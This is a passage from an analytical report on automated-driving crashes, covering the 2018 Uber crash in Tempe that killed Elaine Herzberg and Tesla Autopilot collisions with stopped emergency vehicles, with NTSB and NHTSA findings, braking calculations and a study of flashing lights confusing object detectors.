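Uber supplied the data and a playback of what the sensors had registered. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Uber and Volvo employees in the group that examined the automation, so the investigation again depended partly on companies with an interest in the outcome. But the investigators found that Uber's figures for the car's motion agreed with those from Volvo's recorders, and the rest of the log is unfavorable to Uber.

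### How the label kept changing

The table below follows the NTSB's timeline. The distances are calculated from the recorded speeds, assuming that speed changed evenly between entries. They are within 3% of the two distances the NTSB gives, 107 m at 5.6 seconds and 74 m at 3.9 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 110 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
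| 5.2 | 44.6 | 102 m | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | 82 m | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | 74 to 52 m | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane, or static |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 m | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
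| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified the person pushing the bicycle as a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly just before the crash, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

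Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its past positions and treated it as new. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated a newly relabelled object as static too, until the object had kept the same label long enough for the software to record more positions. The software then applied the goal for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that Herzberg would travel north in the left lane, alongside the car. For more than three seconds, the prediction switched between standing still and moving parallel to the car, neither of which would have brought her into its path.

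A straight line through the pedestrian's discarded positions would have shown that she was heading into the car's path. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and she was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The left lane was 4.1 m wide, so she was crossing at roughly 1.7 m per second, a brisk walking pace.

The software also planned poorly because it treated the pedestrian as static. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it had classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far for that plan to work.

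The software could give pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it gave them no goal. Press coverage before the final report concentrated on this gap. Fortune (2019) and Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) both quoted the investigators' statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report adds that the software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed if it detected the person continuously and kept the label "pedestrian". It might therefore have handled someone walking across the same road without a bicycle, if the label had been stable.

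The NTSB did not establish why the labels changed. The bicycle and the darkness are both plausible reasons. A person walking beside a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist. In the forward camera's video, she is visible only in the last two seconds, although people at the scene could see much further than the video suggests. Every label in the log came from radar or lidar, which work in the dark, but the classifier normally combined their data with the camera's. The camera may have provided little useful data until it was too late.

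### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so the delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path. It also gave the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began.

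If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was travelling at 44.3 mph (19.8 m/s) and was about 110 m from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have stopped in 19.8² ÷ (2 × 7), or 28 m. If the software had predicted her path immediately, gentle braking at about 1.8 m/s² would have stopped the car before it reached her.

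At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and had 22 m left. Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared ruled out a stop in that distance, because braking at that rate would have taken 27 m. Stopping within 22 m required about 8.4 metres per second squared, which the tyres and road surface allowed. Police tests on the same road put the car's average braking capacity at 0.92 g, or about 9.0 metres per second squared.

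These calculations assume a level road, brakes that reach full force instantly, and a car that has to stop before the point of impact. Times in the log are rounded to a tenth of a second. An error of 0.05 seconds would shift the distance by about 1 m and put the required deceleration between 8.0 and 8.8 metres per second squared. That whole range is above Uber's limit and below what the car could achieve.

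Instant braking is the most generous of the assumptions. At Uber's jerk limit, the deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, longer than the time left. A full stop from 19.3 m/s within Uber's jerk and deceleration limits needs about 40 m. Even without the one-second delay, a car that obeyed those limits would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact at the latest, shortly after the software had relabelled her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the left lane.

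By the end of the delay, the car had covered most of the remaining distance and was less than 4 m from Herzberg, still travelling at 40.5 mph. The software then sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a decision not to brake for unavoidable collisions, which left even more to the operator.

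### The braking system that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using the car's known speed and position and 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle based on the video. The system detected her at 50 m, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, even though the simulated driver did nothing. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

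The car could have missed her without stopping completely, because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear of its path. The stopping distances above are therefore a stricter test than necessary.

Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain. The car was also travelling close to the system's limit, since the system was specified to avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph. But independent tests support the simulation's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at up to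 37 mph.

If a production car could respond to a person pushing a bicycle across a road, the technology of the day could handle that situation. The difficulty was specific to how Uber's software processed what its sensors detected. An ODD for Volvo's system and one for Uber's could therefore have listed the same road, light and traffic without showing that the two systems had very different abilities.

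### Inside every declared limit

Uber set the operating limits for its Tempe tests itself, and the crash met all of them.

| Uber's limit | Conditions at the crash |
|---|---|
| At most 45 mph | 44.8 mph at the highest point in the last six seconds |
| Urban and rural roads, but no highways | A city road with a 45 mph speed limit |
| Most weather, but no heavy rain or snow | No rain or snow |
| Dry or wet roads, but no accumulated snow | Dry road |
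| Any lighting | Night, with street lamps |
| Pre-mapped routes only | On a designated test loop |

The software enforced the limit on location by preventing operators from engaging the system away from a mapped route, but operators were responsible for following the rules on weather. At Williston, the argument had been about whether Tesla intended Autopilot for that road. That question did not arise at Tempe, because Uber had chosen the road, mapped it and sent its cars along it about 50,000 times.

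Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the system was driving. Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software did not assign jaywalkers a goal. The 50,000 trips do not show that the software could handle jaywalkers by itself, because operators could intervene, drivers and pedestrians could give way, and the software may have labelled many of the people crossing consistently.

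In a 24-hour count requested by the NTSB, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists near the site, probably more than usual because of a nearby musical event. The stretch had no sidewalk, and no pedestrian injuries had been recorded there in ten years, so crash statistics would not have led Uber to exclude it. But a person inspecting the median would have seen bricks laid in an X that looked like a footpath leading to the road, beside signs directing pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

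### The nearest entry in the taxonomy

The closest attribute in the British list is agent type, and anyone writing an ODD for city streets would have included both pedestrians and cyclists under it. But listing both would not have led the writer to consider what happens when the software cannot classify someone as one or the other. The listed values do not distinguish someone crossing with a bicycle from someone crossing without one.

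Crossing away from a crosswalk is a different kind of omission because, in ISO's terms, it belongs to the scenario rather than the ODD. A tester deriving scenarios from "urban road, pedestrians present" should have thought of a person crossing between junctions fairly quickly. To cover Herzberg's case, the tester would also have had to consider a person pushing a bicycle across the road, then check what happened to the system's prediction when the label changed.

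NHTSA's 2017 automated-vehicle policy had already made a similar distinction, listing the ODD and object and event detection and response (OEDR) as separate safety elements. The failure at Tempe falls almost entirely under OEDR. The NTSB acknowledged that it would be difficult to develop a standard measure of how well a system perceives its surroundings, which is one reason it asked for an assessment of a developer's whole approach to safety.

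Illumination is the best candidate for a stand-in. It is a standard attribute, Uber did not restrict it, and a ban on night testing would have kept the car off the road at 9:58 p.m. Crash data give such a ban some support. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg noted that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths occur in darkness. But the rules that discarded past positions also applied in daylight. Daylight might have improved the camera image enough for the classifier to label the person and bicycle consistently, or the label might have kept changing anyway.

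Uber later cut its maximum test speed to 25 mph, or 11.2 m/s. At that speed, a car that detects an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact has 13.4 m left and needs only 9 m to stop at a constant 7 m/s². With the original jerk limit, it would need about 16 m, so the software would still have detected an emergency and held back the brakes. A 25 mph limit would have made the collision less severe, but on these figures the car could have stopped in time only if Uber had also changed its braking rules.

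### Perception, prediction or design

The radar detected Herzberg at over 100 m, then the lidar did, and the system kept tracking an object until the collision. The log contains no sensor or system faults. The failure began with classification, which is part of perception. The software based its predictions on the classification labels, so its prediction was also wrong.

The prediction was wrong because of how Uber had designed the system. Unstable labels are an ordinary error, and the NTSB described object identification as challenging for any ADS. But when a label changed, Uber's system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also assumed that objects it could not identify were stationary, which was unsafe for something detected in the middle of a road. The braking rules then prevented most of the responses that were still possible in the final second.

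The Tempe crash was primarily a design failure, set off by a perception error. In the terms of ISO 21448, the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk, and the insufficiency was in how the software responded to uncertainty about how to classify her. The evidence for that insufficiency is strong, since it comes from the log and from Uber's description of its own software. The evidence that the bicycle caused the changing classifications is circumstantial, because no published test repeated the scene without the bicycle using Uber's software of March 2018.

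### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then its software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian intended to cross the road at any point. Uber phased out the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

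Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. That version correctly classified Herzberg at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. The result comes from the company whose software was under examination, and it cannot show which change mattered most. Because the new software classified her as a pedestrian, the simulation did not test how it would handle a changing label. The result does suggest that neither darkness nor the bicycle made the scene too difficult for sensors like these.

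The company shrank its operating domain at the same time. When the NTSB reported, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The smaller domain reduced the danger from any remaining weaknesses in the software, including undiscovered ones. The software changes dealt with the specific weaknesses that had led to Herzberg's death, and someone reading only the old and new operating limits would not have known about them.

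### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and back at the road about one second before it. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

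The contributing causes the board listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In its findings, the board described the software's handling of labels as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and managed, but it did not include this in the statement of probable cause.

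Investigators found that Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the operators in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. The car had a camera facing the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the company could not supply records showing whether or when it had checked operators for phone use. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and such experience makes complacency likely.

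Visual Expert, a human-factors commentary, disputes the emphasis on the operator, arguing that Uber had far more time and knowledge than the operator with which to prevent the collision. The argument is persuasive about where prevention would have been most effective, since better software would have protected pedestrians from every car in the fleet. It doesn't contradict the NTSB's calculation that an attentive operator could probably have avoided this crash or made it less severe.

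In December 2019, the board sent its recommendations in letters to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state motor-vehicle administrators and Uber. The NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated vehicles on public roads, and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. The letters contained no recommendation to change which roads, weather or lighting companies could test in.

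Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020 but did not charge Uber. She had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, her offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

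## Emergency vehicles stopped on motorways, 2018 to 2023

Between 2018 and 2023, Teslas on Autopilot also hit fire engines, police cars and roadworks lorries that had stopped in or beside a motorway lane, often with their lights flashing. The hazards at Williston and Tempe, by contrast, had been moving across the road. Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways, so a limit on road type would not have prevented these crashes, although it would have prevented the one at Williston.

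### Culver City, January 2018

At about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was heading south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. There had been a collision on the northbound side about 25 minutes earlier. A police car was parked on the left shoulder of the southbound side and a fire engine was parked diagonally across the carpool lane, both with their emergency lights on. The Tesla hit the back of the fire engine at about 31 mph. Nobody was in the fire engine, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

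NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* gives the car's own data for the last 15 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Tesla's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 | Rising from 9 to 18 mph | The car followed one vehicle at 9 to 14 m |
| 7 to 4 | Steady at 21 mph | It followed a second vehicle, and the gap shrank from 45 to 33 m |
| 4 to 3 | About 21 mph | The second vehicle moved right, out of the lane |
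| 3 to 0 | Rising from 21 to 31 mph | With no vehicle to follow, the car accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 | About 29 mph (calculated) | The software detected a stationary object and warned the driver |

This crash was what engineers call a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary one. The driver said he was following a large SUV or a pickup. Either would have hidden much of the fire engine until it left the lane.

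The cut-out left little time, but probably enough for the Tesla to stop. If the car accelerated evenly, it covered about 35 m in the last three seconds. From 21 mph, or 9.4 m/s, it would have needed 9 m to stop at 0.5 g, the braking rate used in the Williston calculation. Even if the software had taken 1.5 seconds to recognise the fire engine while the car went on accelerating, the car could have stopped with about 5 m to spare. The software registered an object only when the car was less than 7 m away, and AEB did not operate. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can achieve.

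The driver was having coffee and a bagel. He noticed the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire engine. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. It did not detect them in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash, but below 25 mph the software gave a reminder only after ten minutes without detecting the driver's hands.

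The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's lack of response to the fire engine, due to inattention and overreliance on the system. It also cited Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving, and his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against. The board did not establish why the software detected the fire engine so late. No camera data were available, and Tesla offered only general points about unusual vehicle shapes and the need for camera and radar to agree, which NHTSA had already reported after Williston.

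The Culver City crash happened on I-405, a divided highway of the kind Tesla told investigators it considered appropriate for Autopilot. However, the owner's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when a vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal one. The crash matched this description except for the speed. The driver had a copy of the manual but had not read it.

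### Why radar-based cruise control discounts stationary objects

A car can follow a moving vehicle for miles and then miss a stopped fire engine, partly because of what radar measures well.

A radar measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of its echo. If a car travelling at 30 m/s is behind a vehicle doing 25 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s, and almost nothing else on the road produces an echo with that closing speed. But the gap to a stationary vehicle closes at 30 m/s, as does the gap to every bridge, sign, barrier and drain cover straight ahead, so closing speed alone cannot distinguish the vehicle from them.

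A radar could use direction to distinguish a vehicle blocking the lane from one parked on the shoulder, but the radars in many cars of this period measured direction coarsely. If a radar can separate objects only when they are at least 4° apart, the two vehicles may register as a single object at 100 m, where 4° spans 7 m, or roughly two motorway lanes. Differences in height are also difficult to detect, because a sign 5 m above the road is less than 2° above the radar's line of sight when the car is 150 m away.

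Designers therefore often program the software to discard echoes from objects the radar has not detected moving, or to ignore them unless the camera confirms a vehicle. If the radar has already tracked a vehicle in motion, the software can keep the track as that vehicle slows, which is how a car can follow traffic to a standstill in a queue. The fire engine at Culver City had stopped before the Tesla arrived, so there was no earlier track to keep.

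In a hypothetical case, a driver covers 15,000 km a year on motorways with one bridge or overhead sign per kilometre. If the software mistook one in a thousand of these for a stopped vehicle, the car would brake hard unnecessarily 15 times a year, each time risking a collision from behind. The same driver might go years without meeting a fire engine in the lane. Discarding the echoes makes almost every journey smoother but relies on the camera or the driver to detect the rare obstacle.

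Regulators also worry about false braking, which cameras as well as radar can cause. In 2022 NHTSA opened an evaluation of unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The hazard was low with the thresholds Tesla had chosen, so the finding doesn't show that Tesla could safely have made the software brake more readily.

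The NTSB described stationary objects as a challenge for makers of driver-assistance systems generally, and cut-outs as an added difficulty. In 2018, Euro NCAP included cut-outs in a preliminary evaluation of cruise control in ten car models. Several models performed inadequately when approaching a stationary vehicle, even in tests without a cut-out.

### Sixteen crashes on the roads Autopilot was meant for

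More collisions with emergency vehicles followed, and NHTSA opened defect investigation PE21-020 on 13 August 2021. Its opening notice, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), listed 11 crashes since January 2018, which injured 17 people and killed one. Electrek (2021) reported that most happened after dark, at scenes marked by emergency lights, flares and other warnings.

In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then it had added six crashes and removed one, at Laguna Beach, because the parked vehicle was out of traffic and had no lights on. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), all 16 crashes then in the case happened on controlled-access highways. Some involved crash attenuator trucks, which carry a large cushion at the back to protect road workers.

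In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a car travels about 230 m in that time, and braking at 0.5 g would stop it in 86 m. Culver City was therefore unusual, because the fire engine came into view only three or four seconds before impact. Some of the other crashes may also have been cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one, and a driver may see flashing lights over the roof of the vehicle ahead before seeing what is in the lane. Still, the average is long enough that sudden reveals are unlikely to explain all the crashes.

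The software reacted in many of these crashes, but too late to prevent them. The forward collision warning sounded immediately before impact in most of them, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the collision. This suggests that the sensors could register the stopped vehicles at short range, but it does not show whether the software failed to detect them earlier or detected them but did not brake.

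NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the crashes. None of the drivers in these crashes took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet every car had detected hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during the final period of Autopilot use. These figures support the NTSB's earlier objection to using hands on the wheel as a measure of attention.

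### The wider pattern in 956 crashes

Crashes into emergency vehicles were only part of a larger problem. By August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault, Autopilot being off, or too little information. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. In 145, the car lost grip while Autosteer was on, usually leaving its lane almost at once. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on, and the car left the road.

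The frontal collisions did the most harm. Thirteen of them killed a total of 14 people. Besides collisions with emergency vehicles, the group included those with the lorry near Warrenton and with a child in North Carolina who had just got off a school bus.

For 109 of the frontal collisions, the agency was able to measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
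|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 frontal collisions with good enough data, the hazard was visible to the driver for at least five seconds. A car travelling at 65 mph covers 145 m in that time, which is enough distance for a driver to react in 1.5 seconds and brake to a stop at 0.5 g. The hazard coming into view suddenly might explain some of the other 50. The 109 include every kind of frontal collision, so these figures do not describe the emergency-vehicle crashes specifically.

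NHTSA could identify the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

Crashes involving a loss of grip are a useful comparison, because rainfall and road surface are standard attributes in operating-domain descriptions. Tesla had advised against using Autopilot in low-traction conditions, but its software still allowed drivers to do so. The agency counted 145 of these crashes, none of them fatal.

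Naming a condition did not stop drivers from using the system in it. The limit would be harder to enforce than one on location, because a car cannot directly measure the grip on the next stretch of road. It can estimate grip from its windscreen wipers, camera and wheel speeds, but it may get little warning of a short flooded patch. Tesla's engineers still had a specific problem to work on, and they later released an update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when a film of water lifts the tyres off the road.

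### Why the agency found a defect in driver engagement

NHTSA treated driver engagement as the defect, meaning the checks and warnings that are supposed to keep a person supervising the system. It could have chosen the late reaction to stationary vehicles instead.

NHTSA believed that a severe crash happened only when Autopilot met a situation it could not handle and the driver was not paying attention. A Level 2 system may lawfully be unable to handle many situations, because the driver is there to handle them. The agency therefore examined whether Tesla had designed Autopilot so that the driver would be ready to do so. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA's closing summary of EA22-002, concluded that Autopilot's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate" for how much it let drivers do.

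After questioning twelve other makers and testing some of their cars, NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a permissive system. In other systems, a driver could adjust the steering by hand and lane-centring would resume automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's adjustments and then switched Autosteer off, which may have discouraged drivers from helping to steer. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

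After the Williston crash, comparison with other manufacturers had counted in Tesla's favour, because their AEB also had trouble with crossing traffic. Difficulty with stationary vehicles was also widespread, so a case based on detection would have met the same objection. Tesla differed from its competitors on driver engagement, so a case based on that avoided the objection. This reason for the agency's choice is an inference from the two investigations, since the agency did not explain it in those terms.

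NHTSA's treatment of driver misuse had also changed. In 2017 it accepted Tesla's precautions against inattentive drivers, but in 2022 it wrote that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

The frontal collisions also occurred across all Tesla models and hardware versions. If a fault in one sensor had caused them, they would probably have clustered in the cars with that sensor. Weak supervision was common to the whole fleet. Poor detection could also be a common cause, because different sensors can have the same difficulty detecting stationary vehicles.

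After the Culver City findings, Tesla said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019) that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". Tesla's published crash rates usually count miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device. NHTSA pointed out that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record in the US, so this measure leaves out most crashes. The comparison should also account for road type, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Neither criticism proves that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA made the narrower claim that attentive drivers would have avoided many of these crashes or made them less severe.

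### The recall, and what has become of the inquiry into it

On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed recall 23V838 for all 2,031,220 US vehicles with Autopilot. It accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the remedy, a software update with five parts:

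- an optional setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and switches off cruise control together with Autosteer if they override the steering;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other controls when the car is off the motorway;
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
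- on some models, larger warnings placed higher on the screen.

None of these affects what the cameras or radar can detect, but the driver of a remedied car should be more likely to be paying attention as it approaches a parked fire engine.

The agency closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry the same day into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six were losses of grip and five followed an accidental override of Autosteer, the same three groups as in the earlier analysis. We cannot tell from these 20 crashes whether the crash rate had fallen without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

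When NHTSA engineers tested the cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update after sale, but NHTSA found that a driver could change it while driving. The agency also asked Tesla why it had released an update to address hydroplaning separately from the recall.

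The inquiry appears to be still open as of October 2026, with no known published conclusion. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had the update in January 2026. Any remaining weakness would therefore have to lie in the remedy itself or in how drivers respond to it.

### Experiments with flashing lights

Neither agency published an explanation of why Autopilot reacted so late to emergency vehicles in particular. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, with colleagues at Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, suspected the flashing lights. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested how such lights affect software that detects objects in camera images. Press coverage such as *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds* (Hope, 2024) refers to an earlier version of the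 paper, which used the name EpileptiCar.

An object detector gives each object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1. The designer sets a threshold, and the software ignores anything below it.

In the main experiment, the researchers fixed red and blue emergency lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for 15 seconds and on for another 15. The researchers ran every frame through four widely used detectors, YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, their confidence fluctuated, and the researchers reported drops below 0.4 for three of the four. In one pair of frames, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

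The researchers repeated the test with cameras from seven driver-assistance products and a smartphone. Two of the products were Level 2 systems, the Tesla and a car from an unnamed manufacturer, and the other five were cheaper add-on cameras. With the same four detectors, the scores again became less stable when the lights came on, so the effect does not depend on one camera. The tests do not show how the seven products' own software would have responded.

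Another test linked the changes more closely to the flashing. The detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured from the same kind of lights. Feldman and colleagues also tested whether three tracking programs could bridge the gaps between detections, but they did not.

The effect depended on the colour of the lights and on how dark it was. With blue lights alone, Faster R-CNN gave the car a confidence score of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With red and blue lights, about 20% of the scores fell below 0.4. The researchers also filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from 5 m away as daylight faded. Confidence stayed high in daylight, even with the lights on. In complete darkness, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in the brightest conditions. A system with a detection threshold of 0.5 would still have detected the Fiesta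 in that test, but would have missed it in some frames if the threshold were 0.7.

Part of the problem may be that the detectors had seen few such scenes in training. The researchers added artificial emergency lights to about 27,500 night-time driving images and retrained the detectors on a dataset that included the altered images. On real video of emergency vehicles, Faster R-CNN's average confidence rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Retraining alone raised YOLOv3's average only from 0.50 to 0.54, but it reached 0.71 when the researchers first removed the glare from the images.

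These results make flashing lights a plausible contributor to the crashes at night. The lights do not explain the Culver City crash well, because it happened in the morning and the effect was weak in daylight. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector or its video of the crashes, and they acknowledge that their findings may not apply to that detector. They also do not explain why the radar did not help.

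At 1.3 flashes a second, a driver who can see the scene for eight seconds sees about ten flashes. If the detector recovered between flashes, it would have had about ten chances to register the vehicle before impact. The lights could have hidden the vehicle throughout only if the software needed a longer unbroken series of detections than the gaps between flashes allowed, or if the vehicle was too far away to detect for most of that time. Tesla's records could show which, but they are not public.

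Some indirect support comes from outside the laboratory. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light, so Tesla had evidently worked on the problem by then. The agency also told Feldman and colleagues that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately when flashing lights were present, but it did not say which systems or how often.

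### Four possible deciding factors

The emergency vehicles in these crashes were often stationary, at an unusual angle and showing many flashing lights. At Culver City, another vehicle also hid the fire engine until a few seconds before the crash. The table lists these features separately and compares each with the 2020 British list.

| Possible factor | Evidence from the crashes | Entry in the British list |
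|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | Present in all 11 of the original crashes; Tesla's manual warned of it | Named: parked and stationary vehicles count as traffic |
| Sudden reveal | Recorded at Culver City; an average view of eight seconds makes it unlikely as a general cause | None; it belongs to the scenario |
| Flashing lights | Most of the original 11 crashes happened after dark; the experiments used other detectors | Only something broader, artificial illumination |
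| Unusual position or shape | The fire engine stood diagonally; Tesla said that unusual shapes can delay classification | None |

The most likely explanation for these crashes is that the emergency vehicles were stationary. This fits crashes by day and by night, whether or not the vehicle came into view suddenly, and has a known technical basis. In 2024, cars using Ford's BlueCruise hit ordinary stopped cars, so a system can fail in this way even when the stopped vehicle has no flashing lights and is not shaped like a fire engine.

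Radar filtering cannot be the whole explanation, however. Tesla began leaving radar out of some new cars in 2021, and the agency found frontal collisions across all hardware versions. Camera-based software may also need time to tell that a distant vehicle is stationary, because the vehicle's image grows very slowly at first. For the 16 crashes, nobody has published sensor records like those from Tempe, so the evidence for this factor is much weaker than the evidence about Uber's software.

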